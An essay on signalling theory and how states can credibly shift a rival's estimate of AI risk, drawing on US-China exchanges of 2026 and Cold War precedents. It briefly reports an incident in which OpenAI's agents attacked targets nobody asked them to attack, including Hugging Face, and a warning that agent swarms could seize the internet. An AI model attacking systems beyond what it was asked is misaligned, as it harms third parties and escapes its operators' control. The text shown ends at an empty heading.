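# Changing a rival state's estimate of AI risk: which observable actions make a message credible

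## The beliefs a state may want to change in a rival

Governments that compete in artificial intelligence (AI) act on their beliefs about what a rival's systems can do, what the rival plans to do with them, and how likely the technology is to cause a disaster that neither side wanted. A government's estimate of risk is the probability and size of harm it assigns to an AI development, whether the harm would come from the rival or from the technology itself. These estimates affect how fast a government builds, what it restricts and what it will negotiate about, so its rivals have reason to try to change them. They do so through diplomacy, public statements, joint research, demonstrations and sometimes covert campaigns. These are all influence operations in the broad sense of organised attempts by a state to change a rival's beliefs. Much of the theory comes from the study of signalling, which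 economists such as Michael Spence developed for markets in the 1970s and political scientists later adapted to crises between states.

An exchange in September 2026 illustrates how a message about AI risk can fail to persuade a rival. On Saturday 12 September Dario Amodei, chief executive of the US company Anthropic, called in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) for developers to slow the rate at which they improve their models. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of AI agents (programs that act on their own) could take over the internet, and he wanted democratic governments to try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. He also asked Washington to keep advanced chips from China. People's Daily's *Anthropic CEO's China-targeted AI curbs driven by commercial interests* (2026) quoted his prediction that such measures would widen America's lead over the next three to five years. An editorial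 in the Global Times, a state-run tabloid, dismissed the essay as a "Cold War playbook" whose true agenda was to curb China's AI development, according to The Straits Times' *China’s Global Times blasts Anthropic’s calls to slow AI* (2026). ABC News' *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO’s call to curb China's AI development* (2026) reports that on Monday a Foreign Ministry spokesman, Guo Jiakun, complained of "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition".

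The people who reacted this way already took the danger seriously, but they concluded from the American warning that the Americans wanted to contain them. The head of China's Ministry of State Security had just called for faster work on a system to prevent and manage AI security risks, as ABC News noted, and the Global Times editorial warned that shutting China out would make a loss of control over AI more likely.

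### Capability, intent and shared danger

A single message can affect three of a rival's beliefs: what the sender can do (capability), what it means to do (intent), and how dangerous the technology is to everyone, including its builders (shared danger). A government can revise any one of these beliefs without changing the other two.

A demonstration is good evidence of capability because a state cannot run a system in front of witnesses unless it has one that works. It can therefore persuade even an observer who distrusts the demonstrator. However, the observer learns only that the demonstrator can do at least this much, and little about what it has kept back. A staged demonstration may also overstate how well the system works under other conditions.

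Performance is much weaker evidence of intent, because a model that finds flaws in software for a defender will also find them for an attacker. According to Just Security's *The Path to War is Paved with Obscure Intentions*, President Kennedy's central question in the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 was how far the Soviet Union was willing to go. He could not learn that by counting the missiles on the island. Intentions can also change faster than a stock of missiles or chips, so a correct judgment of them can quickly become outdated. The best evidence of intent is therefore a choice that would be unattractive to a state with other plans. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University sorts the costs that make such choices informative into four kinds: tied hands, sunk costs, installment costs and reducible costs.

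Unlike the other two beliefs, belief in a shared danger concerns AI systems in general rather than the sender. If advanced AI systems tend to escape their operators' control, they will presumably do so in Hangzhou as well as in San Francisco, and a Chinese laboratory can look for the tendency in its own models without trusting any American. In principle, this makes the belief the easiest of the three to change between enemies, but in practice the sender holds some of the best evidence. Amodei based part of his case on an incident in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked targets that nobody had asked them to attack, including the AI platform Hugging Face. An outsider can read published investigations of that incident but cannot rerun it. The forecast of 6 to 12 months is even weaker evidence, because it depends on Amodei's judgement of how fast capabilities will grow.

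Evidence meant to change one belief also affects the others. A warning that AI could soon seize the internet is also a claim about how powerful American AI has become, and a state that hears it may conclude that it must not fall behind. Within two days of the essay, President Trump had dismissed calls for a slowdown, saying "whoever wins AI wins", The Straits Times reported. Safety talks raise a similar problem. Chow (2026), in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*, reported former US officials' view that such talks would give Washington insight into China's advances and vulnerabilities. A Chinese official who reads that has reason to treat an invitation to discuss shared danger as an attempt to gather intelligence on China's capabilities.

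### Why a rival discounts what it hears

A state that stands to gain from a rival's belief has a reason to encourage it whether or not it is true. This incentive to misrepresent is central to the political scientist James Fearon's 1995 explanation of war. In his account, states could often avoid fighting if they honestly shared their private information about their strength and resolve, but each gains by distorting it. *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms* (Quek 2020) states that a person cannot credibly reveal private information when others know she has an incentive to bluff. Honest senders are doubted too, because their words alone don't distinguish them from dishonest ones. A message that is equally easy to send whether it is true or false is called cheap talk.

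A state's incentive to misrepresent depends on which belief it wants to change. It may exaggerate its capabilities in order to deter a rival or attract investment, or understate them to avoid alarming a rival into a crash programme. It will usually want its intentions to look restrained, but sometimes it will want to look resolved. Its incentive to misrepresent shared danger depends on its position in the race, because a state that has fallen behind gains if the leader slows down, while the leader gains from rules that keep every state in its current position. Listeners know this, so they give more weight to statements that go against the speaker's interest.

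Chinese commentators applied this test to Amodei. Liu Shaoshan, a robotics researcher in Shenzhen who said he had once worked with Amodei, told the Global Times that technology companies have strong short-term incentives to portray AI as more powerful and more dangerous than it is. He said that a firm that seems to hold the fate of nations becomes "strategic infrastructure" and its valuation rises. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University pointed to competition from Chinese open-source models, which People's Daily also reported. The commentators could also point to an earlier Anthropic policy paper on AI leadership in 2028, which set out what America needed to stay ahead and put access to chips first.

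Americans reason about China in the same way. NIPP (2026), a July essay from the National Institute for Public Policy, a US think tank, argues that Beijing favours arms control for AI because it intends to cheat, and that it expects American firms to obey the rules while the Communist Party ensures that Chinese firms do not. The essay adds that China knows it is behind in several critical areas. Both claims about China's motives are plausible enough. But a reader who accepts them in full can no longer learn anything from Chinese behaviour at the negotiating table, because they would treat willingness to sign as proof of a plan to cheat and would hardly treat refusal as proof of good faith. The Global Times editorial leaves its readers in much the same position on American warnings.

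A statement can be true even if the speaker has a motive to make it. Anthropic could profit from chip controls and still be right about swarms of agents. But because of the motive, a listener with no other evidence learns nothing from the statement and keeps its earlier belief.

### Signals and indices

In *The Logic of Images in International Relations* (1970), the American political scientist Robert Jervis distinguished signals from indices. A signal is a statement or action that a sender produces to change what an observer believes. Its meaning rests on a shared understanding, as with a diplomatic note or a recalled ambassador, and a deceiver can send it about as easily as an honest state can. An index is evidence that the observer trusts because it seems tied to the fact it reveals. The sender either could hardly fake it or did not produce it as a message. A government's promise to use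 AI only for defence is a signal. A data centre's electricity use is an index of how much computing it does, and an intercepted conversation between officials can be an index of what they intend.

"Signal" and "index" describe how an observer treats a piece of evidence, and the same piece can move from one category to the other. Once a state learns that its rival watches its electricity meter, it can run idle machines to look stronger or hide its computing elsewhere to look weaker, and the meter reading becomes more like a signal. Movement in the opposite direction makes deliberate persuasion possible. If a sender chooses an act so burdensome for a liar that few liars would perform it, the act is still a message, but the observer can treat it much like an index.

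The OpenAI accident, in which the company's own agents attacked an outside firm, looks like a fairly pure index of shared danger, because no company stages such an attack to make a point about risk. Yet Liu's theory of corporate incentives gives a reason to doubt even this, since a firm that gains from seeming to handle dangerous technology might not mind the publicity. Whether evidence counts as an index therefore depends partly on what the observer already believes about the sender's motives. An observer may also mistake something for a message when nobody sent one. CSET warns that not all signals are intentional and that companies, which lead much of the innovation in AI, may have interests at odds with those of their home governments.

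### How far a message should move a belief

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, makes these points exact. Suppose that a sender is one of two types, sincere or insincere, where "type" means the hidden trait that a signal is supposed to reveal. The rival cannot observe the type. It starts with some probability that the sender is sincere, sees a message, and revises:

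P(sincere | message) = P(message | sincere) × P(sincere) ÷ P(message)

In an example with invented numbers, the rival thinks it 20% likely that the sender is sincere, and that sincere states send this message 90% of the time and insincere states 60% of the time. Out of 100 possible senders, 18 of the 20 sincere ones and 48 of the 80 insincere ones send the message, so receiving it raises the rival's belief that the sender is sincere from 20% to 18 in 66, or about 27%. If insincere states sent the message only 10% of the time, 8 of them would send it instead of 48, and the rival's belief would rise to 18 in 26, or about 69%.

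Using odds gives the same answer with less arithmetic. A probability of 20% equals odds of 1 to 4, or 0.25. The rival multiplies these odds by the likelihood ratio to get its updated odds. The likelihood ratio is the rate at which sincere states send the message divided by the rate at which insincere states send it.

| Sincere states send it | Insincere states send it | Likelihood ratio | Belief after the message (from 20%) |
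|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 60% | 1.5 | 27% |
| 100% | 60% | 1.7 | 29% |
| 90% | 10% | 9 | 69% |
| 30% | 2% | 15 | 79% |
| 60% | 90% | 0.67 | 14% |

Making the message universal among sincere states adds almost nothing to the rival's trust, as the second row shows. The strength of the evidence depends on how much rarer the act is among insincere states. An act that most sincere states would decline to perform can still be powerful evidence if almost no insincere state would perform it, as in the fourth row. Quek describes the same mechanism, in which a resolved state separates itself from unresolved ones by sending a signal that they are unlikely to send because of the losses it can bring. In the last row, the rival believes that the message is more typical of insincere states than of sincere ones, so hearing it lowers trust and the sender would have done better to keep quiet.

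The strength of evidence a rival needs also depends on its starting belief. To reach even odds from 20%, it needs evidence with a likelihood ratio of 4; from 5%, it needs 19. Two independent messages with a ratio of 1.5 each would raise its belief from 20% to 36%. A second statement from the same government, made for the same reasons, adds little because an insincere state that sent the first will nearly always send the second. The rival calculates these ratios from its own guesses about the sender. Sincere officials may know that they would never bluff on such a matter, but that knowledge does not enter the rival's calculation.

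Applied to September 2026, the model needs one change, because it sorts senders into sincere and insincere, whereas Amodei could believe in the danger and also want China to stay behind. In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) summarised his plan as international coordination with China on safety "while also holding the line on export controls". An observer in Beijing therefore had to judge both whether he believed his warning and whether he wished to hold China back. People who want to contain China often call for chip controls and other people rarely do, so the essay was strong evidence that he wished to hold China back. It was almost no evidence that he believed the warning, since someone who wanted containment might issue it with or without any fear of AI. A reader who strictly followed Bayes' rule would have become much surer of the wish to contain and scarcely more worried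 about AI. Xiang Ligang, a Chinese technology commentator, called the combination contradictory, which goes too far, because a state can fear a technology and a rival at once. Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society Policy Institute raised a more awkward question in remarks to the Associated Press. She asked what cooperation on frontier safety would look like if Washington wants it while restricting China's access to computing power.

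### What would count as credible belief change

This raises the questions of what the sender must do before the rival has good reason to believe it, and what the rival must do to show that it has been persuaded. The second question is the first with the roles reversed. A rival may feign persuasion to obtain concessions or to lull the sender into slowing down, and it may hide real alarm to keep its bargaining position. The sender therefore has to ask how often an unpersuaded rival would have behaved the same way.

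By that standard, much of the visible evidence is weak. *How Some of China’s Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) found that China had begun to talk more concretely about catastrophic risks and had set up a counterpart to other countries' AI safety institutes. But the new body mainly represented China in international discussions and did not appear to be set up to test advanced models itself. A government with no fear of AI might want a seat in those discussions too. The diplomacy of autumn 2026 raises the same doubt. Two weeks after the essay, the two governments agreed to a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). They had already agreed to a new round of AI safety talks at a summit in May, so the essay should not be credited with this agreement. On 10 November the US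 Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, spoke of exchanging methods for testing models before release and of a direct channel for reporting serious incidents, and said that the two countries would go on competing (The Straits Times, 2026, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*). Actual exchanges of test methods would be stronger evidence than the agreement to hold them.

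The case for thinking that one state can credibly change another's estimate of AI risk, and that the change will matter, rests on five premises:

1. Evidence that bears on the belief exists.
2. The rival can see it.
3. An insincere state would not have produced it, or would have done so far more rarely than a sincere one.
4. The rival reads it as the sender meant it.
5. The new belief changes what the rival does.

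These premises can hold or fail separately, so even if each had an 80% chance of holding, given that the ones before it held, the whole chain would hold only about a third of the time. When the evidence is secret, the first premise can hold while the second fails. A government may have alarming test results but decline to show them because the details would also reveal what its models can do. CSET notes this tension between being open in order to signal and protecting security. The incentive to misrepresent undermines the third premise, which is where the September essay was weakest.

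The fourth also failed in that case, for reasons that had little to do with the essay's argument. Amodei runs a company, but Stan (2026), in *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*, observed that China's commerce ministry had treated his personal post as White House policy and cited it as further proof that the United States was pursuing technological hegemony. The President of the United States was rejecting the main proposal at almost the same time. Beijing's reading had some basis, since the chip controls Amodei wanted to keep were already US policy, but it meant that Beijing took a private citizen's warning as a state's manoeuvre.

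Signalling theory offers little guidance on the fifth premise, because it explains when a government should change its belief but not what the government will do afterwards. A government that comes to accept that AI is extremely dangerous may slow down or press for an agreement. It may equally decide that its rival must not be the first to get such a dangerous technology, and spend more on developing it.

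## Diplomatic and public statements

When a president or a ministry speaks about AI, a rival has less reason to doubt who is speaking than Beijing had with Amodei, but as much reason to doubt the words. Such statements are usually cheap talk, which in game theory means that the sender's payoff depends on the facts and on how the listener responds, but not on the message itself. Cheap talk can still inform the listener, depending on what the sender wants the listener to do.

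### When cheap talk informs

Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel showed in *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982) that cheap talk conveys less as the interests of sender and listener move apart. In an AI version of their standard example, the danger of a technology lies between 0 and 1, every value is equally likely, and only the sender knows the true value. The rival chooses a level of caution and wants it to match the danger. The sender wants the rival's caution to exceed the danger by a fixed amount, b, perhaps because a cautious rival builds more slowly. Each side's loss is the square of the distance between the level the rival chooses and the level that side prefers.

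Suppose that danger and caution are measured from 0 to 1, and that the sender wants the rival's caution to exceed the true danger by b, which is 0.1. The rival cannot trust an exact report, because it knows that a sender who expected to be believed would add 0.1 to the true figure. A rougher report can work, in which the sender says only whether the danger is below 0.3 ("low") or above it ("high"). A rival that hears "low" chooses a caution of 0.15, the middle of the range, and one that hears "high" chooses 0.65. If the danger is exactly 0.3, the sender would like a caution of 0.4, which is equally far from both. It does better by saying "low" at any lower danger and "high" at any higher danger, so it tells the truth. With two grades, the cut-off is 1/2 − 2b, which reaches zero when b is 0.25. From there on, the sender's words convey nothing. N grades are possible only if 2N(N − 1)b is less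 than 1, so with b at 0.02 the sender can credibly distinguish up to five grades of danger.

The word "high" is also vaguer than "low", because it covers 70% of the range. A government that wants its rival to slow down is therefore fairly informative when it plays a danger down, but when it raises the alarm, the rival can't tell a serious danger from a catastrophic one. Even this is the best case, because the rival may ignore all messages, which would leave the sender no reason to choose them carefully. A rival that overestimates b will also disregard honest reports.

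A shared interest in the outcome does not always make a statement credible. The game theorist Robert Aumann pointed out in 1990 that a listener learns nothing from a promise to cooperate if the speaker would want the listener to cooperate even when planning to break it. A pledge to keep humans in command of weapons has this weakness, because a state that intends to automate its own forces still prefers a rival that does not. A warning that one's own AI agents have escaped and may reach the rival's networks is more credible, because a state would seldom want a rival to believe this if it were false.

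Anne Sartori, a political scientist, gave another reason for honesty in *Deterrence by Diplomacy* (2005). A state caught bluffing finds it harder to persuade others in the next dispute, so it may admit that it will not fight over a small matter in order to be believed about a large one. Roughly, a bluff is worthwhile only if today's gain exceeds the chance of exposure multiplied by the value of being believed later. Reputation therefore gives no protection against a lie that a rival will never discover. Sartori applied her argument to the autumn of 1950, when Washington disregarded China's warnings that it would enter the Korean War. She attributed part of that disbelief to earlier threats against Taiwan that China had not carried out.

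A private message can be more precise than a public one because fewer people hear it. During the Cuban missile crisis, Robert Kennedy told the Soviet ambassador privately that American missiles would leave Turkey within four to five months. President Kennedy could not have said so in public without offending his NATO allies. Azusa Katagiri and Eric Min, who studied documents from the Berlin crisis of 1958 to 1963, also argue that private messages are more precise. But a private promise is easier to deny, whereas a leader who breaks a public one may lose support at home (a case of tying hands).

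### Three pledges and their wording

The pledges on AI that American and Chinese leaders have exchanged since 2024 are a hard test of credibility, because two of them concern the most secret parts of both armed forces. Pekingnology's *Chinese, U.S. readouts of Xi-Biden meeting in Lima* (2024) compiles the texts that each government published after Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in 2024. For the Washington summit of September 2026, The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) quotes the White House fact sheet, and Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) gives the Chinese version.

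The Shenzhen meeting is less well documented. The United States had not yet published its own account when The Straits Times ran the Bloomberg report *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*. The American words in the table come from a television interview Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent gave a day after the meeting, reported in The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. The Chinese words are Xi's, which Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) took from Xinhua.

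| Meeting | American wording | Chinese wording |
|---|---|---|
| Lima, 16 November 2024 | Biden and Xi "affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons" | Biden and Xi "stressed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons" |
| Washington, 23–25 September 2026 | "a bilateral communication channel for SI incidents" | "a communication channel for AI-related incidents" |
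| Shenzhen, 19 November 2026 | Humans "should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes" | The two countries should "ensure that AI always remains under human control" |

### Lima: nuclear weapons

The two Lima sentences differ by one verb. Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, said the two countries had never made this statement before (The White House, *On-the-Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan*, 2024). GZERO Media's *China says no to AI-powered nukes* (2024) reported that the statement followed months of resistance.

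The US and Chinese texts differ more in the surrounding sentences. In the White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024), the leaders also affirmed the need to address the risks of AI systems and improve AI safety, and stressed prudence in developing military AI. The Chinese text instead has international cooperation and "AI for good and for all", and does not mention risks, safety or other military uses. Beijing seems to have accepted one narrow sentence and left the broader ones to appear only in the US readout.

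Even in the shared sentence, the leaders only affirmed a need and did not commit to do anything. The phrase "the decision to use" leaves either country free to let AI interpret radar data or recommend a target, as long as a person gives the order. A system that could launch without such an order would clearly breach the statement. A less obvious breach would be to give an officer three minutes to approve a machine's recommendation and no other information to judge it by.

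Neither country could easily detect such a breach in the other, because satellites can't show changes to software and command procedures. In the 1980s, the Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter to allow retaliation after its leaders were dead. By most accounts it left the last step to officers in a bunker, but outsiders learned of the system only after the Cold War.

The Lima pledge is probably true. A leader has strong reasons to keep the launch decision for himself, whatever he thinks of AI. The main exception is a state that expects to lose its leaders in a first strike. But these reasons existed before the leaders met, and nearly every nuclear government would sign such a pledge, so the signature adds little to what a rival could already infer. Beijing reportedly resisted for months, which makes the signature slightly more informative because it suggests that Beijing saw some disadvantage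 in signing. However, a negotiator may also withhold a concession he does not mind making, hoping to get something in return.

### Washington: the dialogue and the incident channel

In September 2026 the US and Chinese statements matched in substance but differed on what to call the technology. The White House said that the two countries had agreed to call it "super intelligence", or SI. Trump wrote that Xi "seemed to like" the term, according to NDTV Profit's *China-US AI Talks*. A Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesperson said only that China respects the Americans' choice of term, as reported in Xinhua's *China respects U.S. choice on what term to use for artificial intelligence* (2026), and Xinhua went on writing "AI". The difference need not change what the channel covers, since the Trump administration uses SI as a new name for all AI, but it shows that one government announced a joint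 agreement that the other did not confirm.

Both versions have a more serious gap. Berkowitz noted that it was unclear which incidents would call for using the channel and what each side would tell the other. In his November speech, Bessent added that the dialogue should "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems", according to The Straits Times. That still leaves each government to decide which incidents are serious, including whether an attack like the one OpenAI's agents made on Hugging Face would qualify.

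Washington and Moscow made a more exact commitment in their 1971 nuclear accidents agreement. Each promised to notify the other immediately of any accidental, unauthorised or unexplained incident that involved a possible nuclear detonation and could create a risk of nuclear war. A government that stayed silent after such an incident would plainly have broken its promise.

The most likely breach of the AI channel is that a state fails to report an incident. The other side would find out only if the incident reached its own networks or someone leaked the story. An unanswered call is easier to notice. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined to speak to his American counterpart, and the Pentagon knew immediately that the channel had failed.

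The credibility of a message on this channel depends on when it arrives. Suppose an American AI system is spreading through Chinese servers. If Washington reports this before Beijing notices, the report is strong evidence of an accident, because a deliberate attacker would be giving up surprise. If Washington calls after Beijing has found the intrusion, its claim that this was an accident is less convincing, because an attacker would say the same. The channel therefore works far better for early warnings than for explanations after the fact, and a government that waits until it has fully investigated an incident may no longer be believed.

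### Shenzhen: military decisions

In one interview, Bessent described the Shenzhen agreement as three different rules: humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, AI should not be autonomous for "major military actions", and "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". A commander who orders a thousand drones to destroy an enemy's air defences and lets them pick their own targets would break the first rule, which covers any decision, but comply with the third, because a human launched the operation.

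In the passage on AI that Global Times took from Xinhua, Xi called for closer coordination against safety risks and for AI to stay under human control, but did not mention military decisions. He was also proposing what the two countries should do, whereas Bessent reported an agreement. The Chinese readout did include a pledge to cooperate more on AI, according to The Straits Times. Xi may well have agreed in private to what Bessent described, but until Beijing publishes a matching statement, it can deny having made the promise, which makes it hard for a rival to accuse it of breaking one.

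Trump's own account was broader and vaguer. At a press conference on 20 November he spoke of "joint guardrails", and he told a Fox News correspondent that both leaders wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes", according to Frudd (2026), in *Bessent*. He also told reporters, much as he had in September, that "whoever wins SI wins". A Chinese official has to guess which of these remarks Trump meant for Beijing and which for American voters and investors.

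A breach would be hard to prove even in wartime. Drones that keep choosing targets after the enemy has jammed their radio links are probably acting without a human, but a defender cannot tell whether an officer approved the list of targets beforehand. Because "involved" and "major" are undefined, the accused government could usually argue that it had complied.

### The chip rule and Trump's speech

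On 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced AI chips. The rule also covers chips in overseas data centres, where Chinese firms had been able to rent computing power without importing hardware. Bessent said afterwards that the most advanced chip China could buy under licence was still the H200, a second-tier Nvidia chip. China's foreign and commerce ministries objected, and the commerce ministry threatened countermeasures. On the day of the meeting, Trump told the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) forum that regulation could hamper innovation, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026).

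On one reading, these acts make the pledge hard to believe, because a government that tightens a technological blockade and rejects common rules is talking about safeguards only for show. Xi had stated the general principle in Lima, where he told Biden to match words with actions and added that "a man cannot establish himself without credibility". He Weiwen of the Center for China and Globalization, a Beijing think tank, told the Global Times after Shenzhen that Washington needed to take concrete steps to undo the harm.

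Bessent gave the opposite reading. He called the race and the pledge two very different matters and said keeping a human in major military operations had "nothing to do with competition". In the same interview, he called Chinese models dangerous and said American laboratories had to stay ahead because that was the best defence against them.

Bayes' rule helps to decide between the readings because an observer applying it must specify which belief the act is supposed to change. One such belief is that the United States will keep humans in command of its weapons. A state that intends to do so has nearly as much reason to deny China chips as a state that does not. If, to use invented numbers, the first kind of state tightens chip controls 80% of the time and the second kind 85%, an observer who was 70% sure of the pledge should now be 69% sure. Another belief is that Washington would accept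 limits that reduce its lead. If a United States willing to accept them would have tightened chip controls 50% of the time and an unwilling one 90%, again with invented numbers, an observer who was 30% sure of its willingness should now be 19% sure.

Bessent is right about what the pledge literally said, and the critics are right if they took it as a sign of wider American restraint, which it never promised. Trump's speech bears more directly on that wider belief than the chip rule does, because it was about rules for AI itself. But the speech was also cheap talk, and Trump spoke up for moderate regulation shortly afterwards. An observer who discounts the pledge as cheap talk should discount the speech as well. Beijing may also see the chip rule as the work of officials more than of the president. Alicia Garcia Herrero, an economist at the bank Natixis, told Bloomberg that Beijing saw divisions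 within the administration behind the latest curbs and had reason to protect its relationship with Trump.

Events after the Lima meeting offer some support for keeping the issues separate. On 2 December 2024, sixteen days after the meeting, the Biden administration tightened its chip export controls, and Beijing responded the next day by banning exports of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States. Neither government is known to have withdrawn the sentence on nuclear weapons. This suggests that both regarded it as separate from the trade restrictions, although a government also has little reason to withdraw a sentence that does it no harm.

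The act that bears most closely on Shenzhen came on 30 September, when Secretary of War Pete Hegseth announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command to expand the military's use of AI and drones, as Frudd reported. Such a command could keep a human involved in launching every major operation, but would find it much harder to keep one involved in every military decision. If it goes ahead, a Chinese planner has good reason to assume that only Bessent's narrowest wording describes American policy.

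### What talk has achieved

The pledges have given the two governments some shared language. Both Lima texts included "human control", Xi used the phrase again in Shenzhen, and in November Bessent spoke of keeping human judgement in command of the technology. An official on either side who wants to argue against automating a decision can now quote their own leader. This internal use may matter more than any effect on the rival, although it is harder to observe from outside.

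The incident channel is useful even if neither government trusts the other's intentions, as long as both want to avoid mistaking an accident for an attack. The two governments also agreed in September to speed up work on military crisis communications. According to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026), the summit produced no major breakthrough, but analysts valued its working groups as a way to stop disputes from escalating.

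Talks also let governments negotiate steps that require them to give up more. In Geneva in November 1985, Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev declared that a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought. Two years later they signed a treaty that abolished a class of missiles and let inspectors watch the destruction. The five recognised nuclear powers, including Russia, repeated the declaration on 3 January 2022. Seven weeks later Russia invaded Ukraine, and Vladimir Putin soon put Russia's nuclear forces on heightened alert. The words were nearly identical on both occasions, so observers had to look at what the governments did next to learn where they would lead.

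As a modest first step on AI, the two governments could publish the Shenzhen pledge as one sentence in both languages, define "major" and "involved", and list the incidents that each must report. This would settle what counts as a breach, though detecting one would require other means. Sartori's mechanism requires a shared definition because a state can lose a reputation for honesty only if others can tell that it has broken its word. Trump and Xi are expected to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December (Ng, 2026, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*).

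## Actions that cost the sender something

A government whose statements are doubted can instead do something that a dishonest government would find too costly to copy. Political scientists call this a costly signal. It is convincing only if a sincere state would accept the cost and an insincere one would not, and for some messages no such cost exists.

### The separating condition

Let G be what a sincere state gains if its rival believes it, and B what an insincere state gains if the rival believes it. Either state can send the message only by paying a sunk cost, c, which it never recovers. The sincere state will pay as long as c is no higher than G, and the insincere state will refuse as long as c is above B. The cost therefore separates them only if

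B < c ≤ G

Suppose a government claims that it is building AI to defend its own networks and has no plans to attack its rival's. If the rival believed this, it would cut back its own attack programme. That cutback is worth 10, in some common unit, to a sincere government, but only 4 to an insincere one, which expects the rival to discover the truth within months. If an action meant to back up the claim costs 3, both kinds of government take it and the rival learns nothing. If it costs 6, only the sincere government takes it, because it gains 4 overall while the insincere one would lose 2. If it costs 12, neither takes it. Any cost above 4 and up to 10 would work, and a sensible government picks an action near the bottom of that range.

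Now suppose a surprise attack on an unguarded rival would do enormous damage, so that the deception is worth 15. An insincere government will then accept any cost that a sincere one will, and higher costs too. A cost of 12 would even count against the sender, because only an insincere government could gain by accepting it. When B is greater than G, no value of c satisfies the condition.

Sunk costs tend to make threats credible more easily than promises of peace. The state readiest to fight for a territory is usually the one that values it most, so it has the most to gain from a successful threat. But a promise of peace can be worth more to a state that means to exploit its rival's trust than to one that means to keep its word. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) argues that sunk costs fail for this reason when a state is about to gain a decisive lead in AI.

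An act can distinguish a sincere government from an insincere one if it costs the insincere one sufficiently more. In Spence's original model of the job market, education works as a signal because able workers find it easier to acquire. Suppose that opening AI laboratories to foreign visitors would cost 5 units to a government with nothing to hide, and 20 to one that would first have to move or abandon a secret programme. Even if being believed were worth 15 to the insincere government and 10 to the sincere one, only the sincere one would gain from opening its laboratories.

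In practice a rival does not know B and has to guess how it varies. Suppose that deception is equally likely to be worth anything from 0 to 10 to an insincere state, and that all sincere states will pay up to 10. At a cost of 6, 40% of insincere states would still pay, so a rival that began 20% sure of the sender's sincerity should be 38% sure after seeing it pay. At a cost of 9, only 10% of them would pay, and the rival should be 71% sure. These figures assume that the rival can see the cost and judge its size; if it can't, the spending won't make the message more credible.

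### Four kinds of cost

*Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (Fearon 1997) distinguished two kinds of costly signal. A leader can sink costs, for instance by mobilising troops, or tie hands by creating a penalty that applies only if the leader later fails to act. Quek noticed that these differ both in timing and in whether the cost depends on later conduct, which leaves two more combinations, which he called installment costs and reducible costs. CSET's 2023 report *Decoding Intentions* applied all four to AI, and the examples in the last column of the table come from it.

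| Mechanism | When the cost falls | Does it depend on later conduct? | Military example | AI example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tying hands | Later | Yes: the sender pays only if it breaks its word | A public threat to intervene | A public commitment to test AI models |
| Sunk cost | At once | No | Building a nuclear base abroad | Building large test facilities |
| Installment cost | Later | No | Running the base | Keeping account of how data centres use AI chips |
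| Reducible cost | At once | Yes: the sender recovers it by acting as promised | Building bomb shelters | Investing in AI models that people can interpret |

Most real acts combine several of these costs. Before the planned American intervention in Haiti in 1994, President Clinton ordered a mobilisation that cost money immediately. Fearon classed it mainly as tying hands, because calling it off publicly would have embarrassed the president. The nuclear base combines a sunk cost with an installment cost. Fitting out existing European airbases to store American nuclear weapons cost a total of $384 million, and Quek estimated that maintaining one such base costs about $260 million a year. The bases add little to American military strength, because the United States could reach the same targets with missiles based at home. They work as a signal because they are expensive and because the United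 States accepts the risk of an accident or theft by keeping weapons there.

Test facilities are a clear sunk cost but a poor sign of restraint, because a military that plans to attack with AI also needs weapons that work. CSET's other example of a sunk cost, licensing and registration rules for algorithms, better distinguishes restrained states from others. A government that wanted its companies to race whatever the consequences would hesitate to slow them with paperwork. But a government can repeal its rules, so a rival cannot treat the whole cost as sunk.

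Installment costs have the same weakness, since a sender can stop paying, and Quek expects observers to discount them accordingly. Their advantage is that they remain informative when governments change. A facility that one president built is poor evidence of the next president's plans, but continued payments for monitoring show that the current leaders still want it. CSET also applied the idea to Anthropic, which had held back its chatbot Claude until another firm released a comparable product. CSET read the delay as a costly sign that the company would not cut corners, though an outsider would have had trouble telling whether Anthropic was holding Claude back or the product was not ready.

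Reducible costs are the least intuitive kind. A state that builds shelters or evacuates civilians pays now and recovers some of the value only if war comes, when it loses fewer people. These measures reduce its losses in a war without making it more likely to win. When President Kennedy revealed the Cuban missile crisis to the public on 22 October 1962, he announced that the families of American personnel had left the base at Guantanamo that day. Soviet military intelligence later reported an order for American hospitals to prepare for casualties, which was among the last intelligence Nikita Khrushchev received before he wrote his letter of 26 October proposing a settlement. In Quek's survey experiments, reducible costs were the only kind that made a threat more believable even when they were small.

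Building shelters signals a willingness to fight. To signal restraint, a state must spend money that it can recover only by keeping the peace, which is harder to arrange. CSET suggests investing in models whose reasoning people can inspect, taking part in setting AI standards, and adopting different design principles. Interpretable models may well repay the investment, but they would do so for an aggressor too, since a commander who intends to attack also wants to know what a weapon will do. Building data centres for customers in the rival's country comes closer to a true reducible cost, because the state earns its money back only while those customers keep buying, and they would presumably stop after an attack.

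### Bluffing and the risk of war

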